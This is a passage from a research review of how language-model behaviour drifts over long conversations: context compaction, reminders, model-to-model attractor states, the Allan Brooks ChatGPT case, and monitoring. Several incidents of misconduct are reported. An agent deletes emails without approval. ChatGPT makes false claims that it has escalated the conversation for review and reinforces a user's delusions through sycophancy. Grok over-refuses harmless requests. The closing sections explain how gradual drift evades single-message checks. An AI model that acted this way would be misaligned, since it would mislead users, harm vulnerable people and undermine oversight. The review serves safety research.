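Losing such an instruction can have serious effects. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. The cause is the missing instruction, though to the user this would look like a change of character.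 A manner of speaking probably survives compaction better than a single instruction because it runs through the whole text and each new step of work renews it.

### Effects on the work

Stating a favorite programming language is harmless in itself, so Ding and colleagues tested for practical consequences by asking for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models broke this format 18 to 53 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. Even when they followed it, their answers were about 5 to 7 times as long. Models from other companies mostly followed the format, though several also wrote much longer answers. The session made no difference when the request specified the exact output, such as a single word.

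These problems did not track the drift gap. Opus 4.1 had no gap, yet its answers were 7 to 10 times as long after a session as after filler. Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of the four Claude models but the smallest increase in length, a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. If one internal variable caused both changes, the models whose manner shifted most would be more likely to have the largest increases in length. Four models are too few to settle this, since the same variable may affect each one differently.

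The real session helped models make tool calls, the structured requests by which an agent runs commands or edits files. At 25 points in the main session, three models produced the next call, and a program compared its details with what the agent had actually done. All three did better after the real text than after an equally long piece of another session, written by a GPT model on a different task. Sonnet 4.6's advantage was 0.32 when the recent text involved the same type of task as the next step, and 0.02 when it did not. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the file names, error messages and other task details in the context, not to the change of manner.

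That explanation is convincing, but the benefit is less certain. Many attempts produced no usable call, and when the researchers counted those as failures, only one of the three models still showed a statistically significant advantage.

### What a short reminder changes

The remedy in ContextEcho is two short exchanges, about 78 tokens in all, inserted once between the session and the question. The first states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the second, the model answers a request with a bare command, as an example of the required format. With this reminder, nearly all the models scored close to 3.

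For some models, the reminder went well beyond restoring the original manner. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the reminder, and Opus 4.1 went from 0.88 to 2.77. The reminder also comes close to determining the answers, because a model just told it has no aesthetic preferences is unlikely to describe the code it finds most beautiful.

To separate the content of the reminder from its form, Ding and colleagues tested placebos, which had the same four-message structure but dealt with unrelated matters. These are the average scores for Sonnet 5:

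| Inserted text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about writing headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered summaries | 2.16 |
| Reminder with example | 2.91 |
| Reminder given twice, without example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half as much improvement as the reminder. A brief, businesslike exchange about kilometers apparently makes the next answer more businesslike, which fits other experiments in which recent text had a strong influence. The rest of the improvement must come from the reminder's content.

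The reminder's content made almost no difference to how well the model followed output formats. Sonnet 5 met four strict format requirements 82% of the time after a session without a reminder, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo about units. In an earlier test, the reminder's statement about being an AI corrected only the manner, and its example corrected only the format. A single shift in the model's overall state would not explain these separate effects.

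Unlike activation capping, this remedy needs no access to a model's internal activity. Its effect on manner also lasted. Sonnet 5 still scored near 3 about 100 messages after the reminder, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

### When to remind a model, and of what

Leins and colleagues had models play a student with ADHD and tested whether reminders work better on a fixed schedule or in response to drift. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a questionnaire scored out of 54. On the fixed schedule, a reminder followed the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the drift-based version, a reminder followed whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

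Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no overall advantage over following a schedule, and the typical conversation needed four or five reminders instead of three. A reminder triggered by drift comes only after the portrayal has slipped, while a scheduled one can come earlier.

The content of the reminder mattered more. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. A general request to remember the character reduced the rate of drift by 22–27%, less than the full description did and far less than specific corrections did. The advantage of specific corrections may be overstated, because they were based on the same questionnaire that measured the outcome.

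Each reminder's effect wore off quickly. The score dropped by about 5 points between ratings unless a reminder came between them, in which case it barely changed. Leins and colleagues removed each reminder from the context after one reply. The ContextEcho reminder stayed in the context, which may be why its effect lasted longer. It may also take less support to maintain a model's default manner than a role it has to play.

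Developers of coding agents have developed similar methods through practice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that gradually stopped following early instructions, such as running tests after every edit, once a session passed about 15 tool calls. The developers attribute this to attention dilution. OpenDev now inserts each reminder just before the decision it concerns. For example, if the agent is about to finish with tasks still open, it receives a message listing them. It receives this reminder at most twice, because the agent started ignoring constant reminders or got stuck responding to them. Reminders also worked better as user messages than as system messages. These are the developers' observations, not results from a controlled test, but Ding and colleagues also found that their reminder scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher as part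 of the conversation than as a system prompt.

After compaction, a reminder may have to restore information that is no longer in the context. When Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the instruction about emails, the agent still deleted some without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. They also built a tool that stores such instructions separately and attaches them to each summary. It preserved more than 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested.

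Training can make some reminders unnecessary. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed that reminders tied to the next decision reduced the errors Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made on coding tasks. The model then attempted tasks without reminders. For each failed attempt, a second copy of the model received suitable reminders and calculated how likely it would now be to write each word. The researchers trained the first copy to match those probabilities without seeing the reminders. On 200 test tasks without reminders, errors fell from 446 to 222. Some of that improvement probably came from earlier, ordinary training on successful coding sessions.

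## Models talking to models and settling into fixed patterns

In most of the conversations described so far, a user or a script supplied half of the text. When two language models talk to each other without a task, each reply becomes the other model's next prompt, and nobody changes the subject. Such conversations often settle into a pattern typical of the model. In the best-known case, copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mystical language. A plausible explanation for this exists, but it has not been tested directly. Most measurements cover only the text, so they don't show whether the models' dispositions changed or just their style.

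### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became poetic and spiritual. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of sentences.

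The figure of 90–100% applies only to the philosophical stage. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. The most common emoji appeared in only 65.5%. A spiral emoji appeared in 16.5%, though one conversation contained 2,725 of them. Almost all the conversations therefore used spiritual vocabulary, but probably fewer reached the nearly wordless ending.

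When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage. The model also entered this spiritual state in automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended in Buddhist terms. Anthropic had not trained the model to enter this state.

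### What newer models do

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compared several Claude models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, but no Claude 4.5 or later model reached it. Two of the later models often ended by trading single emoji, which happened in 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking.

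Some newer models still reach the spiritual ending. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual ending within the first half of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

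The two results for Sonnet 4.5 conflict, perhaps because the definitions and opening instructions differed. Anthropic describes the ending as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort each conversation into six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". A quiet, meditative ending might count only under the second definition.

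### Attractors and amplification

An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. The Opus 4 conversations reached the same state from different starting points, including some of the safety tests. To test whether they also return to it after a disturbance, researchers could introduce a new topic once the copies begin using spiritual language and see if that language comes back.

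The main explanation comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Alexander suggests that training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious gave it a slight leaning toward spiritual topics, too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. When two copies talk, each returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. He compares this to having ChatGPT repeatedly copy its own last image until small distortions add up to a caricature. Alexander calls the explanation "just a theory". The interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* gives a similar account but starts from a leaning toward being nice and helpful.

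Suppose each exchange, meaning one message from each copy, strengthens the tone by 10%. After *n* exchanges, a small bias has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. Since 1.1⁷ is 1.95, it doubles in about seven exchanges. The growth has to level off eventually. If *x* is the strength of the tone, from 0 to 1, a simple rule that does this is

tone after the next exchange = *x* + 0.1 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

When *x* is small, it grows by almost 10% per exchange, and at 1 it stops growing. If something lowers it from 1 to 0.9, the next exchange raises it to 0.909, and it continues back toward 1. The value 1 is therefore an attractor, but 0 is not, because even the slightest bias grows. If each copy instead returned a slightly weaker version of the other's tone, the same bias would fade, so a small difference in training could produce very different endings.

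From a starting value of 0.02, this rule takes about 40 exchanges to reach 0.5. But in the examples Anthropic published, Opus 4 already asks about the other model's experience or consciousness in the first message. Amplification can't explain that, because the other model hasn't replied yet. Opus 4 probably raised the subject because the conversation was between two AI systems with no task. Amplification is a more plausible explanation for the later change from philosophy to gratitude and mysticism.

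The most direct test would be to measure the gain by sending one copy messages with different amounts of spiritual language and scoring its replies. If the explanation is right, replies to mildly spiritual messages should be somewhat more spiritual than the messages, and the measured gain should predict how quickly whole conversations change. Researchers could also rewrite one copy's messages in a neutral tone before passing them to the other. If the other copy still drifted, the drift would not depend on a partner that amplifies its tone.

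Another observation in the Mythos Preview system card suggests that such a partner isn't always necessary. When a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi", the model seemed confused for about seven turns and then chose a way to entertain itself, often a serial story. This grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually the model's replies shrank to an emoji or two or a "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the model was probably building on its own earlier replies. Earlier replies can influence later ones in other settings too, but this was a different model with different content.

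The copies' inability to stop may also contribute. Thanking the other person is a normal way to end a conversation, and Opus 4 ended its conversations around that point when it could. If the software requires another reply, the copies have to continue after they have run out of things to say. Mythos Preview's repeated attempts to say goodbye fit this explanation well. Amplification could also play a part, since the copies might strengthen each other's farewells.

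### Debates that end in different regions

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in conversations with an assigned subject. They had models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one side arguing for and the other against. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models.

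Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, to compare replies across topics. Debates between copies of the same model began in a region shared by all the models, partly because every debate on a topic opened with the same statement. The debates then moved apart, and each model's ended in a separate region. Ko and Geiping found similar patterns when they gave both sides a neutral role, repeated some debates with three random seeds, or used a different embedding model.

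To measure how distinct the regions were, they calculated a separation score for each of eight models from its final replies:

separation = mean squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies ÷ mean squared distance to the model's own center

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as evidence of separation. But the score can't fall below 1, and it can be higher even when two models have identical sets of final replies. Suppose each model has final replies at −1 and 1 on a line. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and every reply is at a squared distance of 1 from the center, so the score is 2.

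The score equals 1, plus the other model's spread divided by the model's own spread, plus the squared distance between their centers divided by the model's own spread. Only the last term measures separation, and it makes up 1.09 of Gemini Flash's 4.08 and 0.31 of Nemotron's 1.50. The centers differ, but the scores don't show that the regions are separate.

The same study's silhouette score is more informative. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much closer each final reply lies to others in its own group than to those in the nearest other group. Grouping by model gave 0.066, which Ko and Geiping call weak but positive. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, but that comparison means little because they had already subtracted each topic's average.

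An attractor should also make conversations on different topics more alike as they go on. In three models, the final replies varied less across topics than the openings did, but in the other five they varied more. Ko and Geiping therefore describe broad, "attractor-like" regions, not single endpoints. Some debates still look like the Claude pattern. Claude Opus 4.5, from the generation in which Anthropic no longer saw the spiritual ending, finished one debate with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

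The debates also give some evidence on amplification. A language model scored the replies for flattery from 0 to 1. In the first three turns, six models averaged between 0.34 and 0.40. By the last three turns, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 had risen to about 0.54, while Claude Haiku, Grok and Nemotron had fallen to between 0.15 and 0.28. This would fit a gain that strengthens flattery in some models and weakens it in others. When neither side had an assigned position, however, each model's stated view settled at its own level and did not become steadily more extreme.

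### How models influence their partners

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured each model's share of this movement by projecting its change onto the line between the two models' usual endpoints. A value of 0 means the model ended where it does with its own copy, and 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67.

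Some of this pull may be an artifact. If a debate between copies of a model ends in an unusual place by chance, another debate by the same model would probably end nearer its average, and this can look like movement toward the partner. Ko and Geiping checked for ordinary variation in sideways movement, but not in the pull itself. They could check this by repeating each debate between copies and measuring the apparent pull between the two runs.

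The models' behavior is better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku's output often included comments on the conversation itself, and its partners scored an average of 0.15 higher for such comments than they did when debating their own copies. In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku's output included a question about whether the two models had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite's output then praised the question and began to analyze the conversation in the same way. Where a model ends up evidently depends partly on its partner's text.

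### Whether anything besides style changes

Ko and Geiping measured the models' text rather than their activations, so stable differences of style, such as a preference for bold type or certain stock phrases, could place two models in different regions without any shift in their internal states.

The growing distance between models doesn't rule this out. As the debates continued, the vocabulary narrowed, and the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models increasingly repeated themselves. GPT-4o mini ended one debate by repeatedly calling its partner's commitment "commendable". When a reply contains little argument, its embedding mostly reflects style. The models could therefore move apart in embedding space even if each kept the same style.

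A state shift should also affect a model's answers to questions unrelated to the conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closer to testing this. They placed finished conversations between copies of a model in the context, then gave the models two surveys and a set of safety tests. On a survey of general beliefs about the world, the models now described the world as safer, more enticing and more alive. They also agreed more often that nature is conscious and that morality is relative. The opening instructions alone produced part of the change in general beliefs, but the full conversations had a larger effect.

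Some of these questions are close to what the copies had been discussing, so the safety tests are stronger evidence. They contained 300 harmful requests on subjects such as chemistry and pharmacy. The share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve, considerably in three of them. Grok 4.3 improved modestly but also refused about six times as many harmless requests.

Conversations that reached the spiritual stage produced larger safety gains than those that didn't, but the spiritual content may not be the reason. The two groups of conversations came mostly from different models, and in DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

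These gains are surprising because philosophical conversations about AI moved other models away from their assistant character, and those models gave harmful answers more often when they were further from it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not measure activations, so it is unclear whether their models moved along the Assistant Axis. Their models received the finished conversation as ordinary text, so the written transcript is enough to produce the change.

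## Allan Brooks and the million-word ChatGPT conversation

A drifting model can harm a person who comes to believe what it writes. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe its repeated, false assurances that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the world's safety depended on what he did with it.

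A former OpenAI employee later ran classifiers that the company had already published, and they flagged most of ChatGPT's messages. It is less clear that the length of the conversation caused the behavior, because the model version, ChatGPT's stored memories and Brooks's own messages may all have contributed.

### How the conversation developed

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2025. It began when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi, and Brooks turned to ChatGPT for an explanation. For years he had used ChatGPT mostly as a search engine. He began to see it as "a co-creator, a lab partner, a companion", according to *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users. The conversation produced what looked like a new mathematical framework, "chronoarithmics".

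Brooks wanted proof that the framework had practical uses. ChatGPT responded with supposed simulations in which it cracked industry-standard encryption, which would have put computer systems around the world in danger. When Brooks asked what was happening, Futurism reports, ChatGPT answered, "You're changing reality — from your phone." He began sending out warnings. When he accidentally misspelled the discovery's name as "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment.

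Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and led safety research there, later analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcripts contain more than a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency. It also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

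Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. But the model had earlier parts of the conversation in its context when it answered, and Shnaidman found that asking a model to ignore such text rarely undoes its effect.

Nolan reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) that Google's Gemini helped Brooks stop believing in his discovery. Gemini was a different model and had not taken part in the conversation, so its answer can't show which difference mattered. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it acknowledged that none of the discovery was real. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the episode was the most traumatic thing in his life, and he has spoken publicly to warn others.

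### False claims about reporting itself

Once Brooks understood what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT answered that his language of distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT claimed that the conversation was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident".

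ChatGPT had no way to start a human review, and it could not detect whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler knew OpenAI's systems well, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

By this point the subject was no longer mathematics, and ChatGPT had already admitted that the discovery was false. Its continued fabrications could therefore be a sign of a broad shift in disposition. They could also be an ordinary fault of the model, since another user in distress believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Asking for a report in a fresh chat would help distinguish these explanations.

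Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He asked support to escalate his case to the company's safety or legal staff and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt, with files of problematic excerpts, did not help either.

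### What the published classifiers detected

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied emotional use of the chatbot in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). As part of this research, OpenAI released classifiers that check messages for particular qualities, and Adler ran some of these on Brooks's transcripts. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

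These figures would be easier to interpret alongside a rate for ordinary conversations, because a chatbot helping with a school essay may also praise its user. They do limit how long the behavior could have taken to develop within the messages Adler tested. Even if all the unflagged messages had come first, ChatGPT would have agreed unwaveringly in every message after about the first 15%.

In this conversation, single messages were enough to set off the checks repeatedly. That differs from the pattern OpenAI has since described, in which a single message may seem harmless while the broader pattern is concerning. Someone still had to count the flags and act on them. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

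Adler ran the classifiers months afterward, however, and OpenAI had not said whether it was using them on live conversations. The company may have ignored the flags, or it may never have produced them. In either case, better detection would not have been the main remedy. Brooks's emails to the support team described the whole pattern in plain language, and they did not lead to action either.

### Chat logs from other people who were harmed

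*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the largest study of chat logs from such cases. It covers 4,761 conversations from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in total. At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025.

The researchers recruited people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found participants through announcements, word of mouth, journalists' referrals and the Human Line Project, a support organization. They left out chat logs with no sign of delusions. The sample can therefore show what happens in conversations that go badly, but not how common such conversations are.

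They used a language model to label every message for 28 behaviors and checked 560 of the labels by hand. The model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. These are some of the results:

- Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.
- They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.
- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

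The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, so experiences like Brooks's were fairly common in this group.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports of harm, 102 of which involved delusions. These are first-hand and second-hand accounts, and the people who gave them may have misremembered the order of events.

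Severe cases seem to be rare among ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University puts the number of weekly users at 800 million, so that would be about 560,000 people, including some whose symptoms had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

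### Whether length was the cause

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that a model's safety training can partly break down as a conversation gets longer. The chatbot might recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no measurements of this effect.

In the chat logs, claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. The direction of causation is uncertain. Long conversations may weaken a model's safeguards, or a flattering and affectionate model may keep people talking. Most of the conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, although a few very long ones raised the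 average to 82.

A replay avoids part of this problem because the researcher decides how much history the model reads. No available replay is specifically of Brooks's conversation, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 18 people with similar experiences. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. At each user message, a newer model read the real transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored each reply and discarded it, so the next test continued from the original transcript.

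In a separate experiment, they added more of the earlier conversation before these stretches. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. This is close to the failure OpenAI had described.

The added messages also contained more of the original chatbot's bad behavior, which a model might copy, so the researchers estimated the effect of the number of messages while controlling for how often earlier replies had shown the same kind of behavior. Every 100 additional messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment or sentience-related closeness by about 6. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

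So a longer history seems to make some of these behaviors moderately more likely. Length itself may not be the cause, because the extra messages came from the same troubled conversation and the adjustment did not account for what the user had written in them. A control like Ding and colleagues' filler text, such as 350 messages about gardening, would show whether length alone has an effect.

### The model, its memory and the user

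The same histories led to very different results in different models. The table gives the share of replies with delusional content, such as endorsements of a delusion or claims to be conscious.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
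| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

With the same delusional replies in context, GPT-4o scored worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 scored much better than either, so the model version matters a great deal. In simulated conversations, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were closely matched for the first few turns but far apart in the second half. Longer conversations may therefore worsen behavior mainly in models that already tend to agree with the user.

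OpenAI knew that GPT-4o had this tendency. Fortune (2025) reported on May 1 that the company had reversed an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In a statement that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The reversal came around the start of the month of Brooks's conversation, so that update may not have been responsible. But the table suggests that other versions of GPT-4o were also easy to draw into a delusion.

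The effect of stored memories is harder to assess. GPT-4o could read at most 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 100,000 words, so each reply to Brooks could draw directly on at most about a tenth of the conversation. ChatGPT can also save notes about a user and add them to the context of later chats. A note about a mathematical breakthrough would bring the subject back even after the original discussion no longer fit in the context. In February 2026, MIT reported on a user study which found that personalization features can make language models more agreeable over extended use.

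Memory could also help explain why 86% of the original replies contained delusional content, but only 50% of GPT-4o's replies did when the researchers ran it on the same histories. The new runs lacked stored memories and ChatGPT's original instructions. However, only about 64% of the original replies are known to come from GPT-4o, and 26% came from unidentified models. The researchers had also chosen those stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would usually look better anyway. A direct test would run the same conversation with and without the memory notes.

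The user's messages also carry the history forward. In the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Brooks remembered the whole three weeks, which the model could not, and his questions built on what ChatGPT had already told him. The slow, lasting change may have been in his understanding of the situation, with ChatGPT adapting to it at every turn. This does not make him the source of the delusion, because many of his messages expressed doubt, and a model that merely reflected its user would have expressed doubt too.

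ChatGPT may also have inferred from the text what kind of story was under way. Moore, Mock and colleagues read one Qwen model's written reasoning from their replays and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative. A model that treats a conversation this way can continue a fiction that the user believes is real. Lu and colleagues checked the activations of open models for shifts, but nobody outside OpenAI can look for a corresponding shift in GPT-4o because the company has not released the model's weights.

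### What OpenAI has changed and measured since

ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI has rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, and in October it updated GPT-5 to avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated test rated 92% of the updated model's responses as acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The August version of GPT-5 scored 27%, so unacceptable responses fell by 89%. Clinicians comparing the updated model with GPT-4o found only a 39% reduction, even though OpenAI had described the August version as an improvement on GPT-4o. The clinicians and the automated test evidently measured somewhat different things. The clinicians also disagreed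 with each other on roughly a quarter of their ratings.

OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations on a new set of difficult cases. These cases involved requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, where a good reply is easier to define than in a conversation about a mathematical theory. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for giving little detail about its methods and not committing to regular updates.

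Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that it keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

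The May 2026 work covers only suicide, self-harm and violence, so it would not apply to a conversation about a world-changing discovery unless the user also mentioned one of these. The *DelusionEval* replays from August 2026 are better evidence of progress on delusions. They come from outside OpenAI, though it helped to fund them. GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, discouraged harm in 63% of its replies on the relevant histories, compared with 25% in the original transcripts. It still produced delusional content in about one reply in six.

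## Why checks on single messages miss gradual change, and what can be checked instead

Turn-level oversight checks each message separately against a fixed standard. It could have worked in Allan Brooks's conversation, since the classifiers Adler ran flagged most of ChatGPT's messages. Many other shifts are much milder, and a long series of mild changes can pass such a check even when nobody is trying to evade it.

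Trajectory-level monitoring, which follows behavior or activations across many turns, can detect some gradual changes. But it depends on knowing what normal behavior looks like. Also, most available detection rates are for related problems, such as falling accuracy, rather than for changes in the model's character.

### How gradual change gets through

If we check only whether each reply suits the message before it, we can miss a gradual change. Suppose a user describes an idea and a chatbot calls it interesting. The user responds with more enthusiasm, and over the next few turns the chatbot calls the idea promising, then original, then important for the whole field. Each reply is only slightly stronger than the last and looks natural given the user's growing excitement. The change is obvious only when someone compares the latest reply with the first.

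Comparing every reply with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the threshold has to be high enough that ordinary variation rarely crosses it. A small change can then stay below it indefinitely, because the check treats each message separately.

A conversation can be harmful even when no single message in it is. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on an online gaming platform, gives the example of grooming, where the same message can be harmless or unsafe depending on the conversation around it. The researchers therefore grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each before labeling them. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a single reply can harmlessly leave out something that the whole conversation should include. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues examined, for example, Qwen did not encourage an isolated user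 to contact anyone else.

According to *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), safety classifiers such as Llama Guard mainly judge surface wording, so they may miss harm that depends on context and involves no toxic language. The paper proposes estimating emotional tone from the scores a chatbot computes for possible next words, and tracking how that tone drifts. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes more generally that monitors check whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether an answer is good.

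### A running total that triggers an alarm

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a small but lasting change. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The following example uses invented numbers.

A classifier scores each reply for concern from 0 to 1. Normal replies score 0.20, drifted replies score 0.35, and the single-message check flags anything that reaches 0.80. After every reply, the monitor updates a running total that cannot fall below zero:

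new total = max(0, old total + score − 0.28)

It raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.50. The value 0.28 is about halfway between the normal and drifted scores, so a normal reply lowers the total by 0.08 and a drifted one raises it by 0.07. If drift begins when the total is zero, the total grows like this:

| Drifted turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
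| Running total | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The monitor raises the alarm on the eighth turn, while the single-message check never flags anything. Without the floor at zero, 100 normal turns would take the total down to −8.00, and the monitor would then need 122 drifted turns to reach the alarm level.

Real scores vary from one reply to the next, so several high ones in a row can trigger the alarm without any drift. The figures in the next table come from a standard approximation and assume that scores follow a bell curve around the same averages and vary independently from turn to turn.

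| Standard deviation of scores | Alarm level | Average turns until a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 100 normal turns | Average turns to detect drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 15,000 | under 1% | 7.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 200 | nearly 40% | 7.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 7,500 | about 1% | 14.5 |

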